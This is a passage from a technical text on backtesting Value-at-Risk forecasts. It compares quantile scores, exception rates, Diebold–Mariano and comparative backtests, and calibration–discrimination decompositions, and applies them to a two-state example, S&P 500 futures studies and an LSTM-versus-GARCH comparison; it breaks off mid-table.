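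Overshoot adds comparatively little to the score. After a single 5% loss in an otherwise calm market, the GARCH forecast with $a=0.17$ and $b=0.8$ jumps to 5.2 and takes more than two weeks to settle back to 2.3. The total regret over the episode is about 0.12. One exception that exceeds the forecast by an eighth of a percentage point adds the same amount, and the 5% loss that caused the overshoot added 2.65.

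### Scores in the two-state market

With the formula for normal returns, the expected scores of the four forecasters follow from their forecasts on calm and turbulent days.

| Forecaster | Calm days | Turbulent days | Overall | Excess over ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.0267 | 0.0800 | 0.0320 | – |
| Doubling | 0.0267 | 0.1396 | 0.0379 | 19% |
| Halving | 0.0267 | 0.2163 | 0.0456 | 43% |
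| Constant | 0.0386 | 0.1796 | 0.0527 | 65% |

The constant forecaster comes last, although its exception rate is exactly the target 1%. The doubling forecaster comes second, although its forecast is wrong by 7 percentage points on every turbulent day. The halving forecaster's error on those days is half as large, 3.5 percentage points, but adds more than twice as much to the mean score.

About half of the constant forecaster's excess comes from calm days, when the error adds only 0.012 a day, because calm days are nine times as common as volatile ones. The score therefore also penalizes a forecaster for conservatism if it lasts.

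### How a few days can decide the average

Turbulent days make up a tenth of days in this market but a quarter of the ideal forecaster's expected score and 47% of the halving forecaster's. The halving forecaster's score is even more concentrated in exceptions, which occur on 2.1% of its days and account for 46% of its score. They account for only 13% of the ideal forecaster's score, because exceptions are rare and usually small when the forecast is correct and returns are normal. Most of the rest is the 1% charge on capital.

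Real returns have heavier tails than a normal distribution. In a calm year, the ideal forecaster's daily scores add up to about 6.7 on average. If a loss of 10 hits a forecast of 2.33, that day alone adds 7.6 and more than doubles the annual total. A forecaster who happened to state 4 that day would score 1.65 lower, which is enough to offset forecasting 1.67 too high on about 100 other days. With a 1% VaR, the ranking of two methods over a few years may therefore depend on which had the higher forecast on one or two days. Recomputing the ranking without those days is a useful check.

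### No pass mark

Unlike an exception rate, a mean quantile score has no target, because the lowest achievable score depends on how volatile the market was. The ideal forecaster's expected score is 0.0267 in an entirely calm year and 0.0426 in a year with 30% turbulent days. The constant forecaster's expected score in the calm year is 0.0386, which is lower than the ideal forecaster's in the more turbulent year. Scores are therefore comparable only between forecasts for the same portfolio on the same days.

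A forecaster can also have a good score and poor coverage. The halving forecaster has a lower expected score than the constant forecaster, even though it has more than twice the target number of exceptions. A supervisor who chose between the two by score alone would pick the halving forecaster, which breaches its VaR on 12% of turbulent days. That choice is defensible, since the constant forecaster does almost as badly on those days and also wastes capital on the others. But the supervisor would need to look at the exceptions to know how often the breaches occur.

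### Loss functions that count only exceptions

Averaging only the uncovered losses, $\max(L-V,0)$, or their squares does not work for ranking forecasts, because a higher forecast can never make the result worse. The unsquared average does measure how much money the capital failed to cover.

In the two-state market, the average uncovered loss is 0.0041 for the ideal forecaster and 0.0030 for the doubling forecaster, who would appear 25% better. A forecaster who stated 14 every day would beat both with an average of practically zero, but the quantile score of that forecast is 0.14, more than four times the ideal forecaster's.

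What such measures lack is the charge on capital. Nolde and Ziegel give the general form of a consistent VaR score, which in the present notation is

$$\alpha\,G(V)+\mathbf{1}\{L>V\}\,\bigl(G(L)-G(V)\bigr),$$

with $G$ any increasing function. The quantile score has $G(V)=V$. Without the first term, nothing stops the forecast from rising. The size of the charge matters too. If capital cost 5% per unit instead of 1%, the forecast with the lowest expected score would be the 5% VaR, because that is where the extra charge on capital balances the reduction in uncovered losses. With a charge of zero, the best forecast is infinite.

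### Testing a difference in scores

Two forecasts will practically never have identical average scores, so the question is whether the gap could be luck. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test in 1995. Let $d_t$ be the difference between the two forecasters' scores on day $t$ and $\bar d$ its average over $T$ days. The statistic is

$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma_d/\sqrt{T}},$$

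where $\hat\sigma_d^2$ estimates the long-run variance of the differences and allows for correlation between nearby days. If the forecasts are equally accurate and the sample is long, $DM$ is approximately standard normal, so a value beyond ±1.96 rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level.

At the 1% level, the differences in mean quantile score are mostly noise. The higher of two forecasts scores worse by a small, fixed amount on nearly every day and better by a large amount on the rare days with a big loss. If turbulent spells in the two-state market last 25 days on average, the expected gap in score between each forecaster and the ideal one reaches two standard errors after the following number of years.

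| Forecaster | Expected gap to the ideal score | Years until the gap is two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0207 | 2 |
| Doubling | 0.0060 | 7 |
| Halving | 0.0136 | 9 |

The halving forecaster's score gap is more than twice the doubling forecaster's, but it takes a longer sample to establish because it depends on a few large uncovered losses. A conditional coverage test that includes the forecast detects the halving forecaster sooner but is nearly useless for detecting the doubling one. The score is therefore better at detecting overshoot, while coverage tests are better at detecting a forecast that stays too low. These figures overstate the power of the Diebold–Mariano test in practice, because they assume that the rival is the ideal forecaster, and two realistic methods would be closer to each other.

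In short samples the test can even favour the wrong forecaster. If a year has only ten turbulent days, scattered so that the score differences are nearly uncorrelated, there is a 27% probability that no loss on those days exceeds the halving forecaster's 3.49. It then looks as if the ideal forecaster's higher forecast only wastes capital, and the statistic is 3.2 in the halving forecaster's favour. The estimated variance is far too small in such a sample because the large losses that would have raised it did not occur.

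Chen and Zhou show formally that when the target probability is so small that a sample contains only a handful of exceptions, the average score difference does not follow a normal distribution, so the usual comparative test is invalid. They too address this by pooling assets in overlapping groups. They tried this on 92 large US stocks over the 502 trading days of 2023 and 2024. All the forecasts came from GARCH models that differed only in how they estimated the 1% quantile of the noise. One took it from past rescaled returns, one used a fitted skewed t-distribution, and one used extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the tail only.

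All three methods passed the pooled test of exception rates, with p-values between 0.70 and 0.91, but the pooled comparison found that their scores differed, with p-values below 0.001 for every pair. The skewed t-distribution did best and the empirical quantile worst. Chen and Zhou attribute this to estimation error, which is largest when a method makes no assumption about the shape of the tail. Their theory requires a bounded score, so very large losses have less influence on it than on the quantile score.

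Even 14 years of data from a single market may not be enough to distinguish two models by their mean quantile scores. Dimitriadis and Puke scored 1% VaR forecasts for S&P 500 futures from 2008 to the start of 2022. On their scale, the mean score was 4.02 for the HAR model, which uses intraday data, 4.09 for GARCH and 5.11 for historical simulation. The HAR model's lead over historical simulation is significant at the 1% level, but its lead of less than 2% over GARCH is not.

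### Comparative backtests

Nolde and Ziegel want supervisors to use such comparisons alongside the existing backtests. Today a bank passes if the data fail to show that its model is wrong. In a comparative backtest, the supervisor chooses a standard model and compares the bank's internal model with it, using a consistent score. Tobias Fissler, Johanna Ziegel and Tilmann Gneiting had proposed three zones for the result in 2016:

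- Green: the test rejects the hypothesis that the internal model is at most as good as the standard one.
- Red: the test rejects the hypothesis that the internal model is at least as good.
- Yellow: the test rejects neither.

The colours have a different meaning from those in the Basel traffic light, where the zones correspond to different strengths of evidence that a model is wrong. Here the significance level is fixed, and yellow means that there is not enough evidence to tell which model is better. To get into the green zone, a bank has to show that its model is better. This limits the supervisor's chance of accepting an inferior model, which the exception count cannot do.

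Nolde and Ziegel use a simulation to show why exception rates are a poor basis for choosing between models. They generated returns from a GARCH process with heavy-tailed noise. One set of forecasts gave the true 1% VaR each day, calculated from the process itself. Three others used historical simulation with windows of 250, 500 and 1,000 days.

| Forecaster | Exception rate, 5,000 days | Mean score, 5,000 days | Exception rate, 95,000 days | Mean score, 95,000 days |
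|---|---|---|---|---|
| True VaR | 1.08% | 0.0275 | 1.04% | 0.0309 |
| Historical simulation, 250 days | 1.42% | 0.0303 | 1.57% | 0.0427 |
| Historical simulation, 500 days | 1.20% | 0.0309 | 1.34% | 0.0428 |
| Historical simulation, 1,000 days | 0.96% | 0.0302 | 1.16% | 0.0429 |

Over 5,000 days (20 years), historical simulation with the longest window has an exception rate closer to 1% than the true VaR does. The mean quantile score ranks the true VaR first both in this sample and over 95,000 days. In the longer sample, historical simulation's exception rate also gets closer to 1% as its window lengthens, but its scores are almost identical across windows. A longer window brings the average number of exceptions closer to the target without making the forecast for any particular day more accurate.

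A second simulation compared nine feasible methods and the true VaR over 5,000 days. All nine used a GARCH model with an autoregressive term, and six assumed the wrong noise distribution when fitting it. At the 1% level, two of those six had exception rates of 1.0%, slightly closer to the target than the true VaR's 0.9%, but they ranked only fourth and fifth by score. Nolde and Ziegel found that rankings needed at least 1,000 days to become reasonably stable. A supervisor with one year of data would therefore often place a method in the yellow zone or, worse, in the wrong zone.

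They also scored six methods on the NASDAQ Composite index, using 10,920 daily forecasts up to May 2016. A GARCH model with normal noise had exceptions on 2.3% of days and was in the red zone when compared with each of the other five. Those five had exception rates between 1.1% and 1.3%, and their best and worst scores differed by less than 1%. The score easily identified the one clearly bad model, but the exception rate would have too.

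Nolde and Ziegel recommend two stages. A bank's model would first have to pass a test of its exceptions, much as it does now, and then be compared with the standard model. They suggest filtered historical simulation based on a GARCH model with a flexible noise distribution as a possible standard. The first stage provides the pass mark that the second lacks. The second removes the incentive, which the first would create on its own, to look for the passing model that requires the least capital.

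### Other consistent scores

Replacing $G(V)=V$ in the general form with another increasing function gives a different score that is also lowest, in expectation, at the true VaR. The quantile score is the usual choice, but consistency alone gives no reason to favour it. With $G(V)=\log V$, the score becomes

$$\alpha\log V+\mathbf{1}\{L>V\}\,\log(L/V),$$

which requires positive forecasts. Multiplying the portfolio, the losses and the forecasts by ten changes every forecaster's score by the same constant, so differences between forecasters stay the same. If a bank measures its VaR in dollars and its portfolio grows over the years, the ordinary quantile score gives the later years more weight than the earlier ones. The logarithmic score does not. It also copes with heavier tails, since a huge loss enters only through its logarithm.

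For any $G$, the regret formula weights the difference $\alpha-P(L>v)$ at each level $v$ between the true VaR and the forecast by the slope of $G$ at that level. The quantile score weights all levels equally. The logarithmic score weights them by $1/v$, so a given percentage error adds the same regret on turbulent and calm days.

In the two-state market, the logarithmic score ranks the four forecasters in the same order as the quantile score, but it can reverse other rankings. A forecaster who is right on turbulent days but 30% too low on calm ones, stating 1.63 instead of 2.33, has a regret of 0.0102 under the quantile score, which is better than the halving forecaster's 0.0136. Under the logarithmic score the regret is 0.0056, which is worse than the halving forecaster's 0.0032. The quantile score gives more weight to the halving forecaster's error because turbulent days involve larger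 amounts. The logarithmic score depends on relative errors, and since nine days in ten are calm, it gives more weight to the calm-day error.

Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, proved that, given enough data, all consistent scores rank two forecasts in the same order if both models are correct, neither contains estimation error, and one forecaster knows everything the other knows. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the score.

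Real VaR forecasts usually violate at least one of these conditions. Historical simulation is the wrong model for a market with changing volatility, and every GARCH forecast contains estimation error. Two banks may also use different data. Patton's application concerns forecasts of average US inflation rather than quantiles. When he used squared errors, the Federal Reserve's staff beat professional forecasters, who beat consumers. The order changed when he used other consistent scores that put more weight on errors in one direction.

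### Murphy diagrams

Ehm and colleagues showed that every consistent score is a weighted sum of simple scores, one for each threshold $\theta$. At the 1% level, the simple score is 0.99 if the loss is above $\theta$ and the forecast is not, 0.01 if the forecast is above $\theta$ and the loss is not, and zero otherwise.

These numbers correspond to mistakes in buying insurance. Suppose a policy costs 1 and pays 100 if tomorrow's loss exceeds $\theta$. It is worth buying if the probability of such a loss is above 1%, that is, if the true VaR is above $\theta$. Someone who trusts a forecast buys the policy when the forecast is above $\theta$. Buying needlessly wastes 1, and failing to buy when the loss comes forgoes a gain of 99. Divided by 100, these are the two values of the simple score. The quantile score adds up the simple scores over all thresholds, with equal weights.

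A Murphy diagram plots a forecaster's average simple score against $\theta$. If one curve is never above another, the first forecast is at least as good under every consistent score, which Ehm and colleagues call dominance. The ideal forecaster dominates the other three in the two-state market, because a correct forecast dominates any forecast that uses the same information or less. Comparisons among the other three give mixed results. The table shows their expected simple scores at three thresholds, minus the ideal forecaster's.

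| Threshold $\theta$ | Constant | Doubling | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0078 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.0038 | 0 | 0.0038 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0 |

The constant forecaster always states 3.85, and so recommends insurance against losses above 3 even on calm days, when it is a bad buy. At a threshold of 10, only the doubling forecaster gives bad advice. A consistent score with nearly all its weight on thresholds above 7 would therefore rank the constant forecaster ahead of the doubling one, although the quantile score ranks the doubling forecaster far ahead.

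In practice the curves often cross. Nolde and Ziegel point out that in the data examples of Ehm and colleagues, one forecast almost never dominated another, which makes dominance hard to use as a decision rule. Two curves may also cross by chance because of sampling error.

Barendse and Patton (2022), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter*, turned the diagram into a formal test. They compute the Diebold–Mariano statistic at every threshold, take the largest value, and resample blocks of the data to estimate how large that maximum would typically be by chance. The null hypothesis is that the first forecast is at least as good as the second at every threshold. In their simulations, a conventional joint test at the 5% level rejected a true null hypothesis up to 50% of the time. The usual correction for the number of thresholds made the test too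 cautious to find real differences. One of their applications compares quantile forecasts from GARCH models and from RiskMetrics models, which are based on an EWMA.

Patton recommends a simpler course, in which whoever commissions the forecasts announces the single score that will rank them before the forecasters start work. A bank that knows it will be ranked by the quantile score can estimate its model by minimizing that score, as Ormaniec and colleagues do with their LSTM network. If the supervisor then used the logarithmic score, the bank would have aimed at a different compromise between calm and turbulent days from the one that score rewards.

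## Splitting the score into calibration and discrimination

In the two-state market, the constant forecaster has a perfect exception rate and the worst score of the four. Splitting the mean quantile score into three parts explains how both can be true:

$$S = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Miscalibration is the part of the score that a forecaster could remove with a systematic correction, such as raising every forecast by 10%, without new information about the market. Discrimination is the gain from telling riskier days from safer ones. Uncertainty is the score of the best forecast that never changes, so it is the same for every method. A good forecast has low miscalibration and high discrimination.

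Allan Murphy introduced this split in 1973 for probability forecasts of yes-or-no events, and it became a standard tool in meteorology. *The quantile score and its decomposition* (Bentzien and Friederichs, 2014) applied it to quantile forecasts, and *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) extended it to every kind of forecast that has a consistent score. Dimitriadis and Puke added statistical tests for each part and applied them to value-at-risk forecasts.

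### Computing the three parts

The calculation needs the scores of three forecasts over the same days:

1. Score the original forecasts $V_t$. Call the result $S$.
2. Run a quantile regression of the losses on the forecasts, which means choosing $b_0$ and $b_1$ so that $b_0 + b_1V_t$ has the lowest possible mean quantile score. This line is the recalibrated forecast. Call its score $S_C$.
3. Find the single number that losses exceeded on 1% of the days, and score it as a constant forecast. Call the result $S_R$.

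Then

$$\text{miscalibration} = S - S_C,\qquad \text{discrimination} = S_R - S_C,\qquad \text{uncertainty} = S_R .$$

Neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative. The regression's possible lines include the original forecast ($b_0=0$, $b_1=1$) and constant forecasts ($b_1=0$), so its best line scores at least as well as both. Dimitriadis and Puke point out that this holds only if the regression minimizes the same score that the evaluation uses.

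A straight line can correct a forecast that is too low throughout or that moves too much, but it cannot correct one that is right at low and high values and wrong in between. Gneiting and Resin (2023), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, use a more flexible method that sorts the days by forecast and merges neighbouring days into groups until the recalibrated values never fall as the forecast rises. At the 1% level, these groups need to be large, because in a group of fewer than 100 days the estimated VaR is the largest loss. Dimitriadis and Puke prefer the line because flexible methods tend to fit noise.

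A fitted line also picks up some noise. For normal returns with constant volatility, choosing its two coefficients with hindsight over 3,617 days lowers the score by about 0.4% through chance alone, so a measured miscalibration of that size is not evidence that the forecasts are miscalibrated.

### Wrong size and wrong timing

In the two-state market, a late forecaster gives the ideal values five days late. If turbulent spells last 25 days, this forecaster gives 2.33 on the first five days of each spell and 6.98 on the first five days after it. The table shows the expected values, with uncertainty at 0.0527 for every forecaster. Rounding can shift the last digit.

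| Forecaster | Exception rate | Score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.0% | 0.0320 | 0 | 0.0207 |
| Doubling | 0.9% | 0.0379 | 0.0060 | 0.0207 |
| Late | 1.4% | 0.0392 | 0.0004 | 0.0138 |
| Halving | 2.1% | 0.0456 | 0.0136 | 0.0207 |
| Constant | 1.0% | 0.0527 | 0 | 0 |

The doubling and halving forecasters discriminate as well as the ideal one. Each gives one forecast on calm days and another on turbulent days, so a linear correction can turn their forecasts into the ideal ones. Their errors are entirely miscalibration. The late forecaster has almost no miscalibration but loses a third of the discrimination, which no correction based on the forecast alone can recover.

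A slow reaction to volatility therefore mainly lowers discrimination. Overshoot can worsen either calibration or discrimination. A forecast that always rises too far on the right days is miscalibrated. A forecast that jumps after a single large return in a market that stays calm also loses discrimination, because some of its high values fall on safe days.

Conservatism shows up as miscalibration. To isolate it, Gneiting and Resin first add a constant to every forecast to bring the exception rate to its target. The improvement in the score is the unconditional part of the miscalibration, and any further improvement from full recalibration is the conditional part. For a forecaster who is 25% too high every day in the two-state market, miscalibration is 0.0035, and about seven-eighths of it is unconditional. The unconditional share is only a fifth for the halving forecaster and practically zero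 for the doubling forecaster. Miscalibration has no sign, so one has to check the exception rate to see whether a forecast is too high or too low.

### Fourteen years of S&P 500 futures

Dimitriadis and Puke applied the split to one-day forecasts for E-mini S&P 500 futures, which trade almost around the clock. They used log returns from the open to the close of each trading day and measured volatility within the day from five-minute returns.

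The test period ran from the start of 2008 to the start of 2022 and contained 3,617 days. They compared five methods:

- historical simulation with a 250-day window;
- GARCH(1,1) with normal noise;
- GJR-GARCH, in which losses raise the variance more than gains do, with Student-t noise;
- the HAR model;
- MIDAS (mixed-data sampling), which uses a weighted average of realised volatility over the past 20 days.

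HAR and MIDAS use the five-minute returns and assume normal noise. Dimitriadis and Puke estimated the parameters of the last four methods on data from 2000 to 2007 and kept them fixed for the following 14 years. They updated the historical simulation window daily.

The table gives the split for three of the methods at the 1% level, on the study's scale. Uncertainty is 5.579. The last column is the score minus miscalibration.

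| Method | Exception rate | Score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 2.3% | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 3.75 |
| GARCH | 1.8% | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 3.94 |
| Historical simulation | 1.3% | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 5.04 |

The method with the exception rate closest to 1% has the worst score, and the one with the highest exception rate has the best. Historical simulation's discrimination is 10% of the uncertainty, compared with 29% for GARCH and 33% for HAR. In the two-state market, a forecast based on exact knowledge of the state would reach 39%.

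HAR's lead over GARCH, 0.071, is not significant, so the study does not establish which of those two is the better VaR forecast.

### Which backtests each method passed

The next table gives the p-values of seven backtests at the 1% VaR level. A p-value below 0.05 conventionally rejects the forecast. The one-sided tests reject only if exceptions are too frequent.

| Test | Historical simulation | GARCH | GJR-GARCH | HAR | MIDAS |
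|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kupiec | 0.137 | 0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Basel count, one-sided | 0.024 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Christoffersen, joint | 0.149 | 0.002 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Nolde–Ziegel, one-sided | 0.124 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Regression of loss on forecast | 0.321 | 0.006 | <0.001 | 0.003 | <0.001 |
| Dynamic quantile | 0.002 | 0.023 | 0.002 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
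| Dynamic quantile with forecast | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| *Exception rate* | *1.3%* | *1.8%* | *2.0%* | *2.3%* | *2.3%* |

All seven tests reject each of the four volatility models. Historical simulation passes four of the tests, including the two best known, Kupiec's and Christoffersen's. It fails both dynamic quantile tests because its exceptions are predictable from those of the previous four days. It also fails the one-sided count test, which rejects at a smaller excess of exceptions than Kupiec's test does because it allots none of its error rate to forecasts that are too high.

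For the 5% VaR, the results are quite different.

| Test | Historical simulation | GARCH | GJR-GARCH | HAR | MIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kupiec | 0.700 | 0.266 | 0.161 | 0.298 | 0.266 |
| Basel count, one-sided | 0.303 | 0.117 | 0.069 | 0.132 | 0.117 |
| Christoffersen, joint | 0.006 | 0.543 | 0.313 | 0.588 | 0.544 |
| Nolde–Ziegel, one-sided | 0.416 | 0.140 | 0.073 | 0.159 | 0.145 |
| Regression of loss on forecast | 0.013 | 0.452 | 0.360 | 0.518 | 0.568 |
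| Dynamic quantile | <0.001 | 0.066 | 0.207 | 0.190 | 0.183 |
| Dynamic quantile with forecast | <0.001 | 0.052 | 0.534 | 0.132 | 0.134 |
| *Exception rate* | *5.2%* | *5.4%* | *5.5%* | *5.4%* | *5.4%* |

Historical simulation again has the exception rate closest to the target and the highest p-value on Kupiec's test. But every two-sided test that checks more than the average rejects it, while the volatility models pass all seven tests. Clusters of exceptions are much easier to detect at the 5% level, where a correct forecast has about 181 exceptions over this period, than at the 1% level, where it has only 36. Dimitriadis and Puke also find markedly worse miscalibration for historical simulation at 5%, while the other four methods rank much as they do at 1%.

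### Why a slow forecast is easy to calibrate

A forecaster who always states the same number can pass the regression of losses on forecasts by being right on average over all days, whereas one whose forecast moves between 1 and 10 has to be right across that whole range.

Historical simulation lies between these extremes, though much closer to the constant forecaster. Because its forecast varies so little, the regression also estimates the slope imprecisely, so the test has less power.

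Among the five methods, those that use more information have higher discrimination at the 1% level, and often higher miscalibration too. Pohle argues that forecasters may often face such a trade-off in practice. The trade-off is not inevitable, since the ideal forecaster has the highest discrimination and no miscalibration.

The study's variance forecasts show a similar pattern. On a score that depends on the ratio of actual to forecast variance, HAR did better than GARCH (1.775 versus 2.522) and had higher discrimination (6.732 versus 5.951). Yet the calibration test rejected HAR's variance forecasts (p = 0.001) and did not reject GARCH's (p = 0.991). HAR's variance score is 30% lower than GARCH's, but its 1% VaR score is less than 2% lower, so HAR loses part of its advantage when the volatility forecast is converted into VaR.

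### What recalibration would do for HAR

HAR has the best score, but losses exceeded its 1% forecast on about 83 days instead of the expected 36. A bank that chose its model by score alone would have too little capital more than twice as often as intended. The score is not very sensitive to this kind of error. If returns are normal, a forecast that is 14% too low every day has exceptions on 2.3% of days, but its expected score is only about 7% worse than the ideal forecast's. HAR's miscalibration is 7.2% of its recalibrated score, so a constant error like this would account for nearly all of the miscalibration.

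Most of the error seems to come from the shape of the tail. At the 5% level, the same HAR volatility forecasts produce exceptions on 5.4% of days, which would mean the VaR was only about 2% too low if returns were normal. Returns had more extreme losses than the normal 1% multiplier of 2.326 allows for. Student-t noise did not solve the problem for GJR-GARCH, which had exceptions on 2.0% of days, perhaps because its parameters were estimated on data from before the financial crisis.

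Recalibration would reduce HAR's exceptions to about 36 and its score from 4.018 to 3.75, an improvement of 6.7%. If GARCH were recalibrated as well, HAR's lead over it would grow from 1.7% to 4.9%. Historical simulation's score would improve by only 1.5%, since its weakness is timing.

Lowering the exception rate from 2.3% to 1% requires raising the VaR forecast by 17% if returns are normal and by about 27% if they follow a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The bank then has to hold extra capital for as long as it uses the model.

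These gains depend on a correction estimated with hindsight from the same 14 years. A bank would have to estimate the correction from past data, and two years of data contain only about five losses beyond the true 1% VaR. Filtered historical simulation is a practical version of the same idea, since it corrects the level of the forecasts but not their timing.

### Testing one part at a time

Dimitriadis and Puke test whether two forecasts have equal miscalibration, or equal discrimination, much as the Diebold–Mariano test compares whole scores. The normal approximation behind that test breaks down if both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because the estimates cannot fall below zero and their difference is then no longer normal. The test therefore has to rule out two possibilities, equal miscalibration above zero and no miscalibration in either forecast. Let $p^+$ be the p-value from the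 normal approximation, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the p-values from testing each forecast's calibration separately. The combined p-value is

$$p = \min\bigl(1,\ \max(p^+,\ 2\min(p_1,p_2))\bigr).$$

For HAR and historical simulation at the 1% level, the separate p-values are 0.003 and 0.321, so the second term is 0.006. The test rejects equal miscalibration at the 5% level only if $p^+$ is also below 0.05. The test of equal discrimination replaces the separate calibration tests with tests of whether the regression slope is zero.

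Testing calibration and discrimination separately can reveal a difference between forecasters that does not show up in the total score. For example, the average scores for inflation forecasts by professional forecasters and consumers in the United States did not differ significantly over 154 quarters (p = 0.284), but the professionals' discrimination was significantly better (p = 0.037).

In simulations with 500 observations, tests of calibration or discrimination alone rejected more often than the Diebold–Mariano test when the forecasts differed only in the part being tested. The discrimination test's advantage was largest for extreme quantiles. But in one design at the 1% level, it also rejected too often when the forecasts had equal discrimination, though this problem shrank in longer samples. Two years of daily 1% forecasts are therefore too few for a firm conclusion about discrimination.

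### What a supervisor should want

Dimitriadis and Puke conclude that backtests that check only calibration give banks the wrong incentive. Such tests may require a bank to abandon the HAR model but let another keep historical simulation, which is slow to respond to an emerging crisis. Dimitriadis and Puke call this a "potentially serious shortcoming in current banking regulation". They also question judging risk forecasts mainly by regressing losses on them, since that test favours forecasts that barely move.

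*Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) simulates daily returns that are normal with variance 1 and a mean that changes each day. One forecaster knows each day's mean, while the other knows only the long-run distribution. Both forecasters' exceptions are independent and occur with probability 1%, so the Basel traffic light cannot distinguish them. Over 250 days, it put the informed forecaster in the green zone 89% of the time. A comparative backtest against the uninformed forecaster put the informed one in the green zone 88% of the time. With the roles reversed, it would put the uninformed one in the red zone equally often.

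More information does not guarantee a better score, however. Holzmann and Eulert (2014) show in *The role of the information set for forecasting* that it improves the expected score if the forecaster uses it correctly. HAR's volatility forecasts use intraday data well, but the normal multiplier makes the VaR too low.

A supervisor could reply that the rules are meant to ensure that banks have enough capital on average, whatever their skill at forecasting. Nolde and Ziegel call forecasts that meet this standard super-calibrated on average, which for VaR means that the overall probability of an exception is at most the target. Historical simulation comes close to meeting it, but HAR is far from it. Where the capital requirement depends on VaR averaged over 60 days, as in the United States, reacting within days has limited influence on the requirement, and the average level of the forecasts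 matters more.

The Basel multiplier also roughly corrects for HAR's calibration error. An exception rate of 2.3% means about six exceptions a year, which raises the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.76. That 17% increase is what HAR would need if returns were normal. The bank could keep its well-timed forecast and would hold more capital because the forecast's level is too low.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, if exceptions were independent, a bank using HAR would be outside the green zone in 68% of years and in the red zone in nearly 7%. Second, historical simulation gets no penalty for its timing, and capital that is sufficient on average may be too low when losses are largest, as it is for the constant forecaster.

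The two-stage procedure that Nolde and Ziegel recommend would deal with both problems. HAR would fail the first stage, so the bank would have to raise its forecasts before using the model. Historical simulation would probably pass a first stage based on Kupiec's test, but it would fall in the red zone when compared with HAR over these 14 years.

This evidence comes from one US stock index, with parameters held fixed for 14 years. A bank that re-estimated its models regularly might see less miscalibration in its volatility models, and historical simulation would lose less by reacting slowly in a market with steadier volatility. Dimitriadis and Puke plotted the remaining errors against the forecasts and found no evidence against a straight line. But with so few exceptions at the 1% level, this check could easily miss a moderate curve.

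## How rankings changed in a comparison of neural network and GARCH forecasts

On S&P 500 futures, historical simulation had the exception rate closest to the target but the worst score. That result comes from only one market. In 2022, Ormaniec and colleagues used the same two statistics on 25 stock portfolios and eight simulated markets to test whether a small neural network could do as well as GARCH. Their results also let us check how much the ranking of five methods depends on the statistic and the test period.

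### The design

The five methods were historical simulation, the rolling normal estimator, GARCH(1,1) with normal noise, GARCH(1,1) with Student-t noise, and the LSTM network trained to minimize the mean quantile score. Each data set had 7,500 daily returns, or about 30 years. The network trained on the first 80%, and the next 10% was used to choose between versions of it. The last 750 days were for testing. The first 250 of them filled the first window, leaving 500 forecasts of the 1% VaR. A correct method would average five exceptions in 500 forecasts, and each exception changes the exception rate by 0.2 percentage points.

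The GARCH models were fitted to the same 250 returns that historical simulation used, while the network was trained on 6,000 days of data and its weights then stayed fixed. A year of returns is very little for fitting a GARCH model, so the GARCH models might have done better with a longer history.

### Simulated markets

The eight simulated markets followed GARCH processes with normal or Student-t noise, in which the variance depended on one to four past squared returns. Ormaniec and colleagues generated 100 test samples from each. They gave the GARCH estimator, but not the network, the form of the process and the type of noise, so the estimator only had to fit the parameters.

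The table gives average results for three of the processes, with the number of past squared returns in the first column. The scores are multiplied by 100 compared with those for the two-state market, so 2.69 here is 0.0269 there.

| Process | Statistic | True VaR | Historical simulation | Rolling normal | GARCH | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, normal noise | Exception rate | 0.96% | 1.52% | 1.67% | 1.11% | 0.87% |
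| | Score | 2.69 | 3.60 | 3.59 | 2.74 | 2.79 |
| One, Student-t noise | Exception rate | 1.11% | 1.45% | 2.10% | 1.30% | 1.02% |
| | Score | 3.43 | 4.56 | 4.66 | 3.56 | 3.75 |
| Four, normal noise | Exception rate | 1.05% | 1.64% | 1.99% | 1.27% | 1.75% |
| | Score | 2.49 | 3.88 | 3.97 | 2.57 | 3.57 |

In the first process, the two statistics agree. GARCH and the LSTM are close to the true VaR on both, and the two equally weighted methods are much worse, with scores about a third higher than the true VaR's.

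In the second process, the LSTM's exception rate is almost exactly 1% and GARCH's is 1.3%, yet GARCH's score is 5% better. The network evidently got the average level right but was less accurate on day-to-day movements. In the third process, the network's average score is 3.57 with a standard deviation of 3.77 across the 100 samples, so it must have failed badly in some of them.

Even the true VaR's exception rate varied between samples, with a standard deviation of 0.39 to 0.53 percentage points, as expected from sampling error over 500 days. Which method comes closest to 1% in a single sample is therefore partly due to chance. The LSTM had the closest rate in 43% of the 800 samples but the lowest quantile score in only 32%.

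At the 5% level, where Ormaniec and colleagues used windows of 50 days, the network had the lowest score in 66% of the samples. Fifty returns are too few to estimate a GARCH model well, so this result reflects the short window more than the merits of neural networks. The margins were also small. For the first process, the average scores were 10.56 for the network, 10.73 for GARCH and 10.36 for the true VaR.

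### A calm test period

For real data, Ormaniec and colleagues used daily returns on 25 portfolios that Eugene Fama and Kenneth French form from US stocks grouped by book-to-market ratio and operating profitability. They tested each method from March 2017 to March 2019, a period with two moderate bursts of volatility, and again from March 2020 to February 2022, which began with the pandemic crash.

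This table covers the calm period, with averages over all 25 portfolios. Ties count for every method involved, so the numbers of portfolios with the closest rate add up to more than 25.

| Method, 2017–2019 | Portfolios with rate closest to 1% | Average rate | Portfolios with best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 14 | 1.60% | 2 | 4.47 |
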